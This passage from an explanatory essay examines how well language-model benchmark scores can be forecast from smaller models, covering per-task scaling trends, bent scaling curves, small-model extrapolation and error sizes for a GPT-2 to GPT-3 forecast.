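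Extrapolating from small models is harder. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) used three models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters, nearly the same range of sizes as GPT-2. Accuracy on single tasks varied considerably from one saved version to the next, especially in small models, while measures based on probabilities gave smoother trends. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), results from small models sometimes pointed in the wrong direction.

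OpenAI has reported one forecast across a much larger gap in compute. As Krajewski and colleagues describe it, the GPT-4 technical report of 2023 extrapolated GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs with about a thousandth of the compute. The measure was the average logarithm of the pass rate, which rises noticeably when a model goes from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred, so it gives a smooth curve where plain accuracy might stay near zero. The forecast covers one benchmark, which OpenAI chose, and the same report notes that individual problems can get harder and then easier as models grow.

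### How many tasks follow a trend at all

The four tasks on GPT-2's opening chart might have been unusually predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed the data from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which had successfully predicted average error over a group of tests from the loss. The 2025 paper plotted each of the 46 tasks separately and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy to read, had no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

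The 39% is a share of tasks, not an error size, and it depends on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that a second research group had also tested, and three behaved differently in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study because its models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses.

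For CoQA, one of GPT-2's four chart tasks, the curve of scores against loss depends on which text is used to measure the loss. The 2024 study included models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve at CoQA sooner as loss fell. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose which text to use.

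For tasks that stay flat and then rise, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve that can bend. With one bend it is

$$Q = a + b\,C^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{C}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

where $d$ is the amount of compute at which the curve bends and $f$ sets how gradual the bend is. The other letters are constants from the fit. They claim considerably more accurate extrapolations than other formulas give, including on arithmetic. (This is the flexible curve that did slightly worse than the simple one in Apple's test.)

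The formula also shows why some jumps can't be foreseen. Suppose $c_1 = 1$ and a model has a tenth of the compute at which the bend comes. If $f$ is 1, the part in large brackets lowers the second term by 9%, which careful measurement might pick up. If $f$ is 0.1, it lowers it by one part in 100 billion. Caballero has also said in a forum comment that the curve can locate the next bend only if $f$ is large enough, and even then only with a very large number of repeated training runs. GPT-3's two-digit addition, which was still below 5% at 1.3 billion parameters, looks like a sharp bend.

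### Four small models and a long reach

The newest test of small-scale forecasting uses four model sizes, as GPT-2's did. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the law for training loss to models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and found that it held up to 268 million, about one order of magnitude further. Beyond that, their forecasts varied widely between separate samples of 128 training runs at each size. The law includes a floor, the loss that no model can get below, and the small models give almost no information about where it lies.

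These forecasts were for the loss, which is easier to forecast than abilities, and the team needed many training runs to make them. They couldn't see the law at all with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, and it was accurate only with 256. Radford and colleagues tuned GPT-2's learning rate by hand, which probably hurt it less than it would have hurt a model of 4 million parameters, because larger models are much less sensitive to their settings.

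Lourie and colleagues also rely on a regularity that would have helped a forecaster in 2020. Models trained on the same text tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, whatever their size. This link breaks when the training text changes, as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. In an extreme case, Apple's team trained models only on C4, and the models scored at chance level on code and maths.

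The error sizes can be put side by side with those from the error-rate formula fitted to the GPT-3 family:

| Forecast | Increase in parameters | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 7 billion to 17 billion | 2.5 times | 2.0 |
| GPT-3 family, 13 billion to 175 billion | 13 times | 5.6 |
| GPT-3 family, 1.3 billion to 175 billion | 135 times | 10.5 |

That is about five points of error for every tenfold increase in parameters. The benchmarks and formulas differ between the rows, and Apple's error is half as large if measured per tenfold increase in compute instead. As a rough guide, though, the expected error for a forecast from 1.5 to 175 billion parameters is about ten points, even if the text and the prompts had stayed the same.

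Rising scores were therefore to be expected. Scores on a noisy task can easily fall after a small increase in model size, but over a 113-fold increase the gain is usually much larger than the noise. GPT-3 beat GPT-2 by about 18 points on Winograd schemas and 26 on CoQA, both well outside an error of ten points. On LAMBADA, the error-rate formula used GPT-2's four scores and predicted a result 6 points too high, which is also an ordinary error for an extrapolation that long.

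The near-perfect forecasts were luck. If errors follow a bell curve and average ten points in size, about one forecast in sixteen will be within a point of the actual score. Fitting the three formulas to the four smallest GPT-3 models' scores on each of five tasks gave fifteen forecasts, and one, for Winograd schemas, was that close.

Better curve-fitting would not have improved the other parts of the forecast. A curve with one bend has six constants, and GPT-2 supplied at most four scores per task, so nobody could have fitted a late jump in arithmetic even if the GPT-2 paper had tested arithmetic. Forecasting the gain from worked examples needed a different kind of data. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models a score from both the training compute and the amount of context in the prompt, which requires measuring the same task with several lengths of prompt.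 According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most methods still need either a family of models at several sizes or benchmark scores from many existing models.
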